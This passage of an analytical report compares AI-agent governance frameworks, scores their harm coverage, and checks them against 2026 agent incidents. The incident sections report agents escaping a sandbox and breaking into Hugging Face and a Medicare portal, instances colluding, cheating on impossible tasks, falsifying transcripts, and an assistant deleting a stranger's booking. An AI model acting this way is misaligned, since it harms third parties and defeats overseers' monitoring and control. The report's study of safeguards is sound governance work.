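Shavit and colleagues would also have the software company test the payment steps separately before launch. They would have the agent "time out" at intervals until a person checked it and authorised it again. If it had started other agents to compare prices or chase deliveries, the firm would need to be able to stop those as well.

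Their accountability rule might leave no one accountable for the 63 errors, because it applies to a party that departed from good practice. If everyone had accepted 99.5% per step as good enough, the AI company, the software company and the firm could all have followed good practice, and a wrong order could still have gone out about twice a day.

IMDA's framework can be read two ways on whether people should approve the 600 automatic orders. Its examples of irreversible actions that may need approval include sending communications and making payments, which would cover nearly every order. But for an agent that mostly works alone, it describes people approving only critical steps, such as payments above a predefined amount. A firm would probably prefer the second reading and choose the amount itself. The first is safer for a new agent whose error rate nobody has measured, and the firm could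 raise the approval threshold as evidence accumulated.

The firm can also use the invented figures as a benchmark for IMDA's override rate. Reviewers who catch 80% of the errors would reject about 23 of the 300 orders, or nearly 8%, so a fall to five rejections a month would be worth investigating. IMDA would leave the firm to decide whether it can tolerate the remaining 63 errors.

Employees would place all 1,000 orders under a strict reading of the low-risk rule from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners. Under a looser reading, the agent could place routine orders the firm had classed as low-risk. The agencies recommend that several agents agree before one acts when the stakes are moderate, and that a person also approve when the stakes are high. An order for cardboard boxes might need no such checks, while a new supplier might need agreement from another agent and approval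 from the head of purchasing.

The agencies' most useful rule here is that the agent must not decide when it needs approval. At Dayos, people decided which types of request belonged in which tier, but the agent judges how urgent and complex each ticket is before resolving it or passing it to a person. If a purchasing agent sorted its own orders and treated one in twenty of the 300 that need approval as routine, 15 riskier orders a month would go out without anybody seeing them. Ordinary software should sort the orders with fixed tests, such as whether the price is below a limit, the supplier is on the approved list and the bank account is unchanged.

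IMDA and the cyber agencies also both suggest using something simpler than an agent. The agencies ask organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes. The firm's old stock program, which reorders boxes when the count drops below a set number, might be able to handle many of the 600 routine orders. If it took all of them, the agent's uncaught errors would fall from 63 to 6 without any extra reviewing. None of the other changes would remove as many of the agent's errors for so little work. The program would make mistakes too, such as reordering boxes for a discontinued product, but an employee could find the cause by reading its rules.

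### The orders that go right

About 814 of the agent's 900 orders would contain no error. A firm that followed any of the three documents would probably count them as successes, but Chan et al. and Google DeepMind's researchers would want to examine them too.

Chan and colleagues would look for slow, cumulative harm. If the purchasing agent slightly preferred suppliers who reply within an hour, and the software company rented the same agent to hundreds of firms, each order would be defensible, but small suppliers without evening staff could lose customers across a region. Chan and colleagues would ask who those suppliers are, whether anyone consulted them and who would notice if they closed.

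IMDA lists biased vendor selection as a harm, and the cyber agencies recommend watching an agent's outputs for signs of bias. But a preference this small may not be visible in any single order, and one firm's records can't reveal a pattern across hundreds of firms. None of the three documents recommends checking, after a year, which kinds of supplier have stopped winning orders. The firm could do this fairly cheaply by letting employees choose the supplier for a random sample of orders and comparing their choices with the agent's. Only the software company or a regulator could make the comparison across all the software company's customers.

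Google DeepMind's researchers would ask whose interests the agent serves, since a correct order can still go to the supplier that pays the software company the most commission. IMDA advises firms to ask agent suppliers about capabilities and data handling, and a firm could add a question about payments from vendors.

### Who cites whom

A chain of citations links most of the documents. In OpenAI's white paper, Shavit and colleagues cite Chan and colleagues and follow their use of "agentic" for a property that comes in degrees. Khoo and colleagues, who wrote GovTech's framework, cite the white paper for two of its practices, limiting an agent's action-space and making its actions attributable. IMDA refers readers to GovTech's framework for detailed controls. An idea could pass from an academic paper to a company and then to two government agencies, and a careless reader would count it four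 times. IMDA's reading list omits the first two works, so someone who checked only that list would miss the connection.

A citation shows that an author knew of a work, but not that the author took a remedy from it. Khoo and colleagues cite OpenAI's practices among works they consider either too narrow or too broad for organisations to apply. OpenAI's bibliography also lists Chan and colleagues' paper twice. One entry is cited for a remark about levels of self-driving, probably by mistake in place of another source, but a program that counted citations would treat it as further evidence of influence.

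The opposite problem arises with the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners. Their reading list is mainly government guidance and security standards, and includes neither Chan and colleagues nor OpenAI. But four matching characteristics in the same order are unlikely to be a coincidence. The agencies probably borrowed the wording, directly or through another document, though the text doesn't confirm this. A comparison should record the two definitions as related and not count the match as independent support for either.

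The cyber agencies and IMDA don't cite each other, but both reading lists include the 2026 list of top ten risks for agentic applications from OWASP, a nonprofit that catalogues common software weaknesses. Their guidance also draws on narrow access, logging, monitoring and emergency stops, which security specialists used long before anyone built agents on language models. The cyber agencies acknowledge this and advise organisations to manage AI risks within their existing security frameworks. Shavit and colleagues likewise describe human authorisation as a standard way to limit serious failures.

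Authors with similar training could have arrived at the same six remedies independently. Their agreement is good evidence that the remedies have worked well enough on people and ordinary software for specialists to keep using them. It is much weaker evidence that the remedies work on agents, which can find unexpected routes to a goal and follow instructions contained in an email.

Tests on agents would be better evidence, but the three documents contain few. The cyber agencies rely on hypothetical scenarios, OpenAI's white paper relies mostly on examples and earlier research, and most of IMDA's case studies describe what a company built without measuring how well it worked. One of the better tests was of an internal agent at City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company. Knovel Engineering, an AI consultancy, used seven accounts with different access rights across four areas of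 the business. Testers used restricted accounts to ask increasingly indirect questions about areas they weren't allowed to see, such as a hotel's quarterly revenue, and compared the answers with those that authorised accounts received. IMDA describes the method and refers readers elsewhere for the results, but the manufacturing firm could copy it by having an employee without payroll access try to get salary figures from the purchasing agent.

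The point of agreement with the best independent support is that human approval becomes less reliable as requests are repeated. Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI based their warning on earlier research into human control of automated decisions, and Anthropic and Microsoft later observed the problem separately. All three companies sell agents and would benefit if approval worked well. For the purchasing agent, this is a reason to rely first on spending caps and withholding tools, which work equally well however many orders it places.

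## Which harms each group stresses

The frameworks recommend similar remedies but stress different harms. OpenAI's white paper has two paragraphs on lost jobs and recommends no practice against hijacking, while the cyber agencies write at length about hijacking and leave out jobs. Coding each document, which means recording which categories from a fixed list it covers, makes such differences easier to see.

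### Ten harms and three scores

| Harm | What counts | Example with the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or unintended actions | The agent makes a mistake, or reaches its goal in a way nobody wanted | It orders ten years' worth of boxes |
| Hijacking and data loss | An attacker takes over the agent, or it leaks, alters or destroys data | A forged email changes a supplier's bank details |
| Misuse by the user | Someone entitled to use the agent uses it to do harm | An employee has it steer contracts to a friend |
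| Loss of control and deception | People can't direct, correct or stop the agent, or it misleads them about what it is doing | It leaves a failed order out of its report |
| Unclear accountability | Nobody can establish what caused a harm or who must answer for it | The firm and the software company blame each other |
| Multi-agent failure | Agents interact and cause harm that testing each one alone would not show | Buying and selling agents push up a price between them |
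| Unfairness and harm to third parties | The agent treats people unfairly or leaves outsiders with a cost, without any attack or misuse | Small suppliers stop winning orders |
| Manipulation and dependence | The agent steers users against their own interests, or they can't easily do without it | It favours suppliers that pay its maker |
| Lost jobs and skills | People lose work, or the ability to do it | Junior buyers never learn to place an order |
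| Society-wide effects | Widespread adoption causes races, correlated failures or concentrated power | Hundreds of firms' agents fail on the same day |

A document scores 0 for a harm it doesn't raise, 1 for one it mentions, and 2 for one it develops and offers a remedy for. A document develops a harm if it explains how the harm comes about or works through an example. A remedy has to be a definite action, so a call for more research or for unspecified policy doesn't count. Where a category joins two harms, such as jobs and skills, developing either one is enough.

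Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, applied a more elaborate version of this method to the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies. They scored each company from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria and published the reasoning behind all 780 scores. They checked whether a company had made a commitment, not whether it was a good one, and the ten-harm matrix has the same limit. They also gave lower marks for discretionary wording such as "may consider". Marking down such wording suits companies' promises, but it would penalise guidance that is meant to be voluntary.

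Coders should fix the version of each document, read the appendices and note the passage behind every score, rather than work from summaries. A one-sentence summary in A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* lists inherited weaknesses of language models, a larger attack surface and reduced accountability. NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance*, a notice from New Zealand's cyber agency, adds risks that arise from agents' behaviour. Neither description would lead a coder to give the guidance a 2 for deception, but it earns that score because it advises checking an agent's reports against logs that the agent can't edit.

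### The matrix

The matrix covers the five main documents and GovTech's framework, in date order. The scores are this report's own, based on a single reading, and no second coder has checked them. An asterisk marks a score that a careful reader could dispute.

| Harm | Chan and colleagues, 2023 | Shavit and colleagues, 2023 | Gabriel and colleagues, 2024 | Khoo and colleagues, 2025 | Australian Signals Directorate, 2026 | IMDA, 2026 |
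|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or unintended actions | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Hijacking and data loss | 0 | 1* | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Misuse by the user | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1* | 2 | 1* |
| Loss of control and deception | 2 | 2 | 2* | 2* | 2 | 1* |
| Unclear accountability | 2* | 2 | 1* | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Multi-agent failure | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Unfairness and harm to third parties | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
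| Manipulation and dependence | 1* | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1* |
| Lost jobs and skills | 0 | 1 | 1* | 0 | 0 | 2* |
| Society-wide effects | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0* | 1* |

Four of the 14 disputed scores depend on what counts as a remedy. Chan and colleagues recommend datasheets and model cards (standard descriptions of datasets and models), partly because these can expose gaps in accountability. This scores 2 because it is a definite action, although it leaves open who should compensate a victim. They also explain why a recommendation system might try to change its users' tastes, but say addressing this in practice remains an open problem, so manipulation scores 1.

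Shavit and colleagues score 1 for hijacking because none of their practices covers it, though a coder could give them 2 for remarking that legibility might reveal an attempted manipulation. They also score 1 for jobs because they ask for "active policy measures" without saying which, and nothing else in the paper supports a higher score. Gabriel and colleagues score 1 for jobs because they discuss displacement but focus their recommendations on testing, public understanding and deceptive uses.

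Other disputes concern harms that a document implies without naming.

- Gabriel and colleagues get 2 for loss of control and deception. They discuss a chatbot that hid the fact that it was software, and they ask developers to monitor assistants and be ready to disable them. Another coder might file the chatbot under manipulation.
- The same paper gets 1 for accountability, because in one example a man comes to distrust his friend for something her assistant did. A strict coder would give it 0.
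- Khoo and colleagues get 2 for loss of control and deception because their risk register has an entry on agents that deliberately pass tasks to other agents to get round controls or obscure responsibility. The register attaches controls to every entry.
- They get 1 for misuse. Their list of hazards includes agents that help with crimes, but a legitimate user with bad intentions fits none of their three ways of failing.

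IMDA accounts for a third of the asterisks. It gets 1 for misuse because it says employees shouldn't be able to use an agent to reach records that are closed to them, although deliberate misuse isn't among its five kinds of harmful outcome. It also gets 1 for loss of control, since it recommends a way to shut an agent down but doesn't explain how people might lose control of one. It gets 1 for manipulation and dependence because it warns that a firm may struggle to carry on when its agent breaks down, but a coder looking only for manipulation would give 0. It gets 2 for jobs and skills only because it advises training staff to keep their skills.

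The last dispute is over which harms affect society rather than a single organisation. IMDA's section on "systemic" risks mostly covers errors that spread through connected agents. Only its example of price-setting software affects a whole market, so IMDA scores 1 for society-wide effects. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners mention critical infrastructure, whose failure would affect many people, but they score 0 because they don't discuss competitive races, correlated failures or concentrated power.

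### Testing the scores with a second coder

Two people who use the same definitions will agree on some cells by luck, so the percentage on which they agree makes the coding look more reliable than it is. The psychologist Jacob Cohen devised a measure that corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each make 200 yes-or-no decisions, judging whether each of ten harms appears in each of 20 documents. Each coder says yes 120 times. Both say yes in 105 cases and both say no in 65, so they agree in 170 cases, or 85%.

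If the two coders had answered at random but still each said yes 60% of the time, they would both have said yes in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of cases and both said no in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so chance agreement is 52%. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.69, which means the coders achieved about 69% of the possible agreement beyond chance.

The same method works with three scores. The matrix contains 9 zeros, 17 ones and 34 twos. A second coder who used the scores in the same proportions but placed them at random would match about 42% of the cells. If a second coder instead disagreed with all 14 scores marked with an asterisk and agreed with the other 46, the two coders would agree on 77% of the cells and kappa would be about 0.60. Weighted kappa would suit this matrix better, because it counts a disagreement between 0 and 2 as worse than one between 1 and 2.

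The second coder should receive the definitions and the documents but not the scores. Practising first on a document outside the matrix, such as Microsoft's taxonomy of failure modes, would help. The two coders should calculate kappa before they discuss anything, because discussion removes the disagreements that kappa is meant to measure.

Lee and colleagues interviewed 35 developers at IBM about the risks of their agents. One researcher coded ten transcripts and drafted the categories with two colleagues. Three coders then divided up the other 25, reviewed one another's excerpts and talked through their disagreements. This is a sensible way to reach a consistent reading, but it doesn't produce two independent codings of the same transcripts to compare.

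The matrix has only sixty cells, so changing a few scores would shift kappa considerably. Kappa also can't be calculated for a row such as wrong actions if both coders give every document a 2, because chance agreement is then 100% and the formula divides zero by zero. The coders should therefore report one kappa for the whole matrix and list their disagreements harm by harm. A high kappa would show that the rules are clear, but not that they are good, because two coders could apply a bad rule consistently.

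### Patterns and exceptions

Every document scores 2 for wrong or unintended actions, and nearly every one does for accountability and for loss of control. The groups differ in the last three rows, which cover manipulation, jobs and society-wide effects. There, the three government documents score 4 of a possible 18 points, and the academic and company papers score 12. Even if every disputed score were settled in the governments' favour and against the other papers, the totals would be 5 and 12.

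The government documents stress much the same harms as people who build agents do. Of the 35 developers Lee and colleagues interviewed, 19 raised inaccurate output and ten raised attacks on the tools and data their agents use. The developers dealt with risks to the product and the business before they considered lost jobs or users' privacy. The governments differ on privacy, since all three of their documents include controls against data leaks.

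Job losses are an exception to the pattern. OpenAI discusses them, even though it sells the technology. Chan and colleagues, who worry most about harm to society, write about the low-paid labour behind AI systems and firms' incentive to automate, but not about the workers whom automation replaces.

Deception is another exception. The document from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners gives it more practical treatment than any other in the matrix, though readers might expect academics to raise it and security agencies to keep to passwords and permissions. Singapore's IMDA doesn't cover it, so an average for the government group would hide how much its documents differ on this harm.

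IMDA is also the only author to get a 2 for jobs and skills. If the category were split, no author would get a 2 for lost jobs, and one would get a 2 for lost skills. Readers who care mainly about employment would do better to split the category before using the matrix.

Chan and colleagues get zeros for hijacking and multi-agent failure, but those two scores are weak evidence about academics in general. Hammond and colleagues devoted a whole report to multi-agent failure, and its risk factors include new opportunities for attackers. If their report represented academia in the matrix, multi-agent failure would be the academics' strongest row. One paper can't represent a whole group, and the same caution applies to the two companies.

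The matrix also scores individual documents, so it can miss concerns their authors raise elsewhere. CADE's *OpenAI outlines policy proposals on economic and safety impacts of advanced AI* describes an OpenAI policy paper on job displacement, misuse, weaker human oversight and the concentration of economic power. The paper includes proposals on labour, so scoring it together with the white paper would probably raise OpenAI's jobs score to 2. But it covers advanced AI in general, and a fair comparison would then have to include the other authors' wider publications too.

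### What a count of mentions hides

If the matrix recorded only whether a document mentions a harm, 51 of the 60 cells would say yes. Shavit and colleagues, Gabriel and colleagues and IMDA would tie at ten out of ten, and the other three documents would tie at seven. Counting only the harms that each document develops with a remedy gives a different order:

| Document | Harms mentioned | Harms developed with a remedy |
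|---|---|---|
| Gabriel and colleagues | 10 | 8 |
| Australian Signals Directorate | 7 | 6 |
| Shavit and colleagues | 10 | 5 |
| IMDA | 10 | 5 |
| Chan and colleagues | 7 | 5 |
| Khoo and colleagues | 7 | 5 |

The cyber agencies move from the bottom group in the left-hand column to second place in the right-hand column because they omit three harms but develop almost all the others. OpenAI offers no remedy for many of the harms it mentions. The right-hand column is more useful to a firm looking for protection, and the left to a researcher who wants to know which harms authors have noticed.

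Length explains part of DeepMind's lead. Gabriel and colleagues wrote more than 200 pages, whereas Shavit and colleagues wrote 18 before their references and Chan and colleagues wrote 16. A long paper has room to discuss more harms in detail, so DeepMind's high score doesn't mean it cares more about each one. The same score can also cover very different amounts of text. OpenAI gets a 1 for two paragraphs on jobs, and the cyber agencies get a 1 for brief advice to watch an agent's output for bias.

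A document's format also affects its scores. Khoo and colleagues attach at least one control to every risk in their register, so almost any harm with its own entry gets a 2. An essay that explores a problem and describes it as unsolved gets a 1.

Publication dates may explain the scores as much as the groups do. Hijacking and multi-agent failure both score 0, 1, 2, 2, 2 and 2 in order of publication. All three government documents are from 2025 or 2026 and the other three are from 2023 or 2024, so the matrix can't show whether governments care more about these harms or just wrote later.

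Comparing two versions of a framework by the same author helps to separate the explanations. The January text of IMDA's framework would have scored lower for multi-agent failure than version 1.5, although the author and intended readers were the same. Stelling and colleagues had a similar problem with Anthropic's safety policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026, after their assessment had closed. They named the version they scored, so readers can see that the score is out of date.

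### Comparison with published mappings

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of published frameworks for AI risk, breaks the paper by Gabriel and colleagues into 20 risks. Sorted into the ten harms, they fall like this:

| Harm | Risks in the MIT list | Score in the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or unintended actions | 1 | 2 |
| Hijacking and data loss | 2 | 2 |
| Misuse by the user | 2 | 2 |
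| Loss of control and deception | 0 | 2 |
| Unclear accountability | 0 | 1 |
| Multi-agent failure | 1 | 2 |
| Unfairness and harm to third parties | 3 | 2 |
| Manipulation and dependence | 7 | 2 |
| Lost jobs and skills | 1 | 1 |
| Society-wide effects | 3 | 2 |

Seven of the 20 risks in MIT's summary of the DeepMind paper concern manipulation and dependence, including emotional dependence, undue trust and relationships with too little friction. The matrix scores this harm 2, the same as wrong or unintended actions, which have only one entry in MIT's list. MIT's summary is therefore a better guide than the matrix to what the paper is mainly about.

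The two mappings disagree about loss of control and accountability. The MIT list has no entry for either, but it does include assistants that are misaligned with their users' interests. That heading is broad and could cover an assistant that deceives people or resists correction, so the score of 2 for loss of control is defensible. The score of 1 for accountability rests on a single example, and MIT's omission is a good reason to lower it to 0.

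One MIT entry, harm to the environment, doesn't fit well under any of the ten harms and went under society-wide effects. Lee and colleagues had the same problem with a much longer list, IBM's AI Risk Atlas. The developers raised three risks that the atlas didn't fully cover: agents violating their own policies, compounding errors and compounding delays. Any fixed list will miss something, so coders should keep an extra row for harms that don't fit and review it before they finish.

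GovTech's table is harder to compare with the matrix because none of its 12 headings is for the harms covered. Khoo and colleagues use it to compare their framework with three others, including OWASP's list of threats to agents and Google's security principles, on points such as the main audience, the unit of analysis and how prescriptive each framework is. They call their own framework "holistic" and rate its coverage of agents as strong, but it has three zeros in the matrix.

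Both can be right, because by "holistic" Khoo and colleagues mean that their framework examines an agent's components, design and capabilities. A developer could describe a purchasing agent completely in those terms without asking whether anyone lost a job because of it. Khoo and colleagues also assigned the rating themselves, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated their framework empirically.

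Even mappings that ask similar questions can disagree. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%, while AI Lab Watch, another assessor, gave them 5% and 20%. Stelling and colleagues scored only the commitments in each company's framework, and attribute the gap to the other assessors' use of wider evidence, such as safety research and the documentation companies publish with their models.

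## Checking the frameworks against the agent incidents of 2026

A score in the matrix shows that an author wrote about a harm, but not whether the warning would have helped anyone. The agent incidents of 2026 allow a rougher but more practical check, because each had a victim and at least one party that could have prevented it. For four of these incidents, this section covers who had described that kind of harm, who had named the party able to stop it, and whether a recommended remedy would have worked.

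Matches are easy to find in hindsight, since a general warning of unexpected behaviour could fit all four incidents. A framework deserves credit only if a reader could have acted on its warning beforehand.

### The four incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. It gave the agents no direct internet access and switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect their full ability. According to a technical report that OpenAI released on 26 August, the agents escaped the test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models and data. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

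OpenAI let three outside researchers from the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research examine the agents' actions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and roughly 700 joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks and had already worked out the answers by cheating. They believed an automated scorer would check how they got the answers, so they looked for clues about it. The real scorer made no such check, and the attack gained them nothing.

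These counts are estimates. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

The Medicare incident happened earlier but came to light later. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, says that the agent failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and the deputy prime minister called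 the impact relatively minor.

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August but did not email Services Australia until 10 September, nearly twelve weeks after the break-in. The team used an address for tip-offs from the public, and agency staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office found out nine days after the email.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency. Reuters reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September. A month later, the company's head of safeguards told an Australian parliamentary hearing that its own search of hundreds of millions of conversation records had found nothing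 similar on Australian sites (Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026)).

The smallest incident involved an Australian gym. ABC News reported on 10 August that an AI assistant had altered the gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the assistant couldn't undo it.

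### Who had foreseen them

| Incident | Closest earlier warning | Party named in advance | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | A group of agents may gain abilities that no member has (Hammond and colleagues) | The system deployer, which must be able to stop an agent (Shavit and colleagues) | Live monitoring, with someone obliged to stop the test |
| Medicare portal | An agent may exceed its authority (Kolt) | The model developer, which sets default behaviour (Shavit and colleagues) | Training the agent to accept a refusal; live monitoring |
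| Anthropic's evaluations | Builders may make errors of design and configuration (the cyber agencies) | Whoever designs and configures the system (the cyber agencies) | Checking that a test can't reach real systems before each run |
| Gym booking | An assistant may favour its user at other people's expense (Gabriel and colleagues) | The system deployer, which builds in approval, and the user, who gives it (Shavit and colleagues) | Approval before any act that affects another customer |

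Earlier warnings existed for all four incidents, and most of the earliest came from academics. In 2023, Chan and colleagues illustrated specification gaming with a boat that circled for points instead of finishing its race. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) uses a boat race to explain the same behaviour in the company's own agents. People were most surprised that the agents divided up the work and reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Hammond and colleagues came closest to anticipating this.

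The cyber agencies' guidance was the easiest to act on. They had warned against letting several agents share one credential, which many of OpenAI's test agents did. They had also advised keeping logs where an agent can't write to them. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of the transcript, always on a small scale. OpenAI says the falsification didn't change the logs its graders and monitors use. The outside researchers didn't check that claim, but if it is right, keeping separate logs worked as the agencies had said it would.

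The frameworks fit the Medicare case less well. Kolt warned about agents that interpret their instructions too broadly, not about break-ins. Under IMDA's risk factors, an agent that researches public spending scores low on sensitive data because it is only meant to read public information. A firm could have followed IMDA's framework carefully and still classed this agent among its safer ones.

Gabriel and colleagues' framework handles the gym case better than the table shows. They judge an assistant by what a user would expect, so an assistant that gets a class by deleting a stranger's place in the queue has failed even though it completed the task.

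### Who could have stopped them

The cheesecake and plane ticket cases raised the question of which company should answer for a mistake. That question hardly arises in the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI was the model developer, the system deployer and the user. The problem of assigning responsibility reappeared between teams inside OpenAI.

An internal OpenAI team noticed the agents' messages and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which on-call staff traced to the tests, but they advised that the tests did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out an internal service. The leaders handling the outage did not understand that the agents were organising among themselves. OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning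 signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the technical report as an account of warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

Monitoring, which every government framework recommends, had therefore partly worked. OpenAI lacked a rule about who had to act on an alert, and how fast. IMDA comes nearest to such a rule when it advises giving leaders, product teams and security teams separate duties, but it wrote that advice for firms that use agents. The white paper's practice of interruptibility requires only that someone can stop an agent, so OpenAI would have met it on 27 June, when staff could have stopped the test and chose not to.

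Human approval would have done little, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and no user was waiting for the results of any one of them. Automatic review looks more promising. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software that its customers get. These figures probably overstate how well the safeguards work, because OpenAI improved its monitors with knowledge of the incident before testing them on it. Even if the real effects are much smaller, the figures suggest that OpenAI protected its customers from its agents better than it protected the rest of the internet from its tests.

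### Tests as a source of harm

In three of the four incidents, the developer was still training or testing the agent. The frameworks recommend testing as a way to reduce risk, which is good advice for the purchasing agent. But testing a model that can break into other people's systems needs its own risk assessment. The test may be riskier than normal use because the developer has switched off safeguards to measure the model's abilities accurately.

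In 2023, Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that they doubted existing sandboxes could hold very capable agents. But they raised this while discussing how to limit agents in use, and none of their seven practices covers what a developer owes the public during testing. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 covers loss of control of its own models, but it concentrates on catastrophes, and the break-in at Hugging Face was far less serious.

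The official response had the same gap. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued a notice about Hugging Face on 24 July and pointed out that the agents had been running without their normal safeguards. But its recommendations are for organisations considering adopting agents, which it advises to limit permissions, keep logs, start with lower-risk uses and expand gradually. These steps would make a hospital or bank safer, but they would not have protected Hugging Face, because the agents belonged to a developer.

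### Victims who never met the agent

All the victims were third parties. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, but neither Hugging Face nor any other victim had asked for the agent's work or could control its settings. Most of the frameworks' remedies protect the firm that uses an agent or the people who talk to it.

Least privilege limits only the access that an owner grants, but any agent with a web connection might find a weakness in a stranger's website that gives it access nobody meant to grant. IMDA's account of external systems focuses on the danger they pose to the agent, through hostile instructions or leaked data.

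Suppose a supplier's site blocks the purchasing agent from seeing a price list, and the agent breaks in to read it. The firm gets a better price, and the employee approves what looks like a sensible order from an approved supplier. The order would pass every check meant to protect the firm, and only the supplier would have been harmed. Approval helps a third party if the request shows how the agent got its information and the employee objects to a method that benefits the firm.

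Unlike the May guidance, which was for organisations that build, sell or run agents, the Australian agency's notice on the gym incident usefully advises potential victims. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that the notice advises people who run online services to expect agents that find and exploit flaws quickly, and people who write the software for these services to scan it and check who is using it. This advice would be demanding for a gym to follow.

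The notice repeats the rule that people should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Booking an exercise class is about as low-risk as a task can be, so a user who followed the rule would have gone ahead. The task was risky because a capable agent was using a booking system that let it change other customers' places, and the user could see neither the agent's capabilities nor the system's weakness. The assistant's developer was better placed to know what the assistant might do, but the notice has no separate advice for developers.

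The duty to tell victims about an incident matters much more to third parties than to users, who can usually see that something went wrong. None of the white paper's seven practices covers it. Gabriel and colleagues asked developers and policymakers to set up ways to report incidents, but set no deadline. Services Australia had not discovered the break-in on its own, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the investigation would examine why (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)). The agency had no reason to repair the portal until OpenAI wrote to it.

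### Agents that nobody meant to connect

Singapore's IMDA and Hammond et al. both recommend testing agents in groups. A developer can follow that advice only if it knows which agents will form a group. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work alone, so nobody had planned a group to test.

Testing the agents one at a time would also have given a misleading picture of how they behaved together. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised that nobody had authorised this. Another agent then posted a go signal with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took it as permission. The hesitant agent might well have passed a test on its own. The message worked much like a prompt injection, except that it came from another agent with the same developer.

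The cyber agencies suggest that several agents should agree before one of them takes a moderately risky step. The agents at OpenAI did consult one another. In one exchange, an agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access and invited objections, and another agent rejected the idea. Some agents refused to take part in the attack, but hundreds of others carried on, and the group encouraged them and divided up the work. Agreement among agents is a useful check only if their judgements are independent, and copies of one model that read the same messages are not independent enough. For an order with a new supplier, the firm should get the second opinion from a different model that hasn't seen the first one's reasoning, or from the head of purchasing.

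### What had changed by November

The developers changed their rules fastest. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the July break-in, OpenAI now requires monitoring of the models' written reasoning in all training and evaluation that involves tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes of a severe alert that it is false. The company is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them. These measures address the particular causes of the break-in, and the 30-minute rule is specific enough for an outside assessor to check.

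Anthropic said in its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

There is a little evidence on whether OpenAI's changes work. At the October hearing, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that the company now monitors tests as they happen and that an alarm goes off if a model uses the internet in an unexpected way. He said this had allowed OpenAI to tell the government of New South Wales within 48 hours about another case of improper access, Infobae reports. That is much faster than the earlier twelve weeks, but the new monitoring did not prevent the intrusion.

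OpenAI apologised for the Medicare breach in late September and promised an Australian task force to help prevent similar breaches, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). The Australian government ordered a rapid review and accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November.

Reports differ on what this commits Australia to. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* says the government will make it mandatory for AI companies to report immediately when their models go rogue, and Albanese also described the reporting as mandatory. But the recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits. The review also raises options for a criminal offence of failing to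 prevent such incidents. The government released neither the review's findings nor any deadlines or penalties. It expects to pass legislation in 2027, and until the legislation appears it is safest to record mandatory reporting as a stated intention.

If the rule passes, it would fill the largest gap in the table, because it would place a duty on the developer, cover agents in testing and benefit third parties. OpenAI has said it would support mandatory disclosure.

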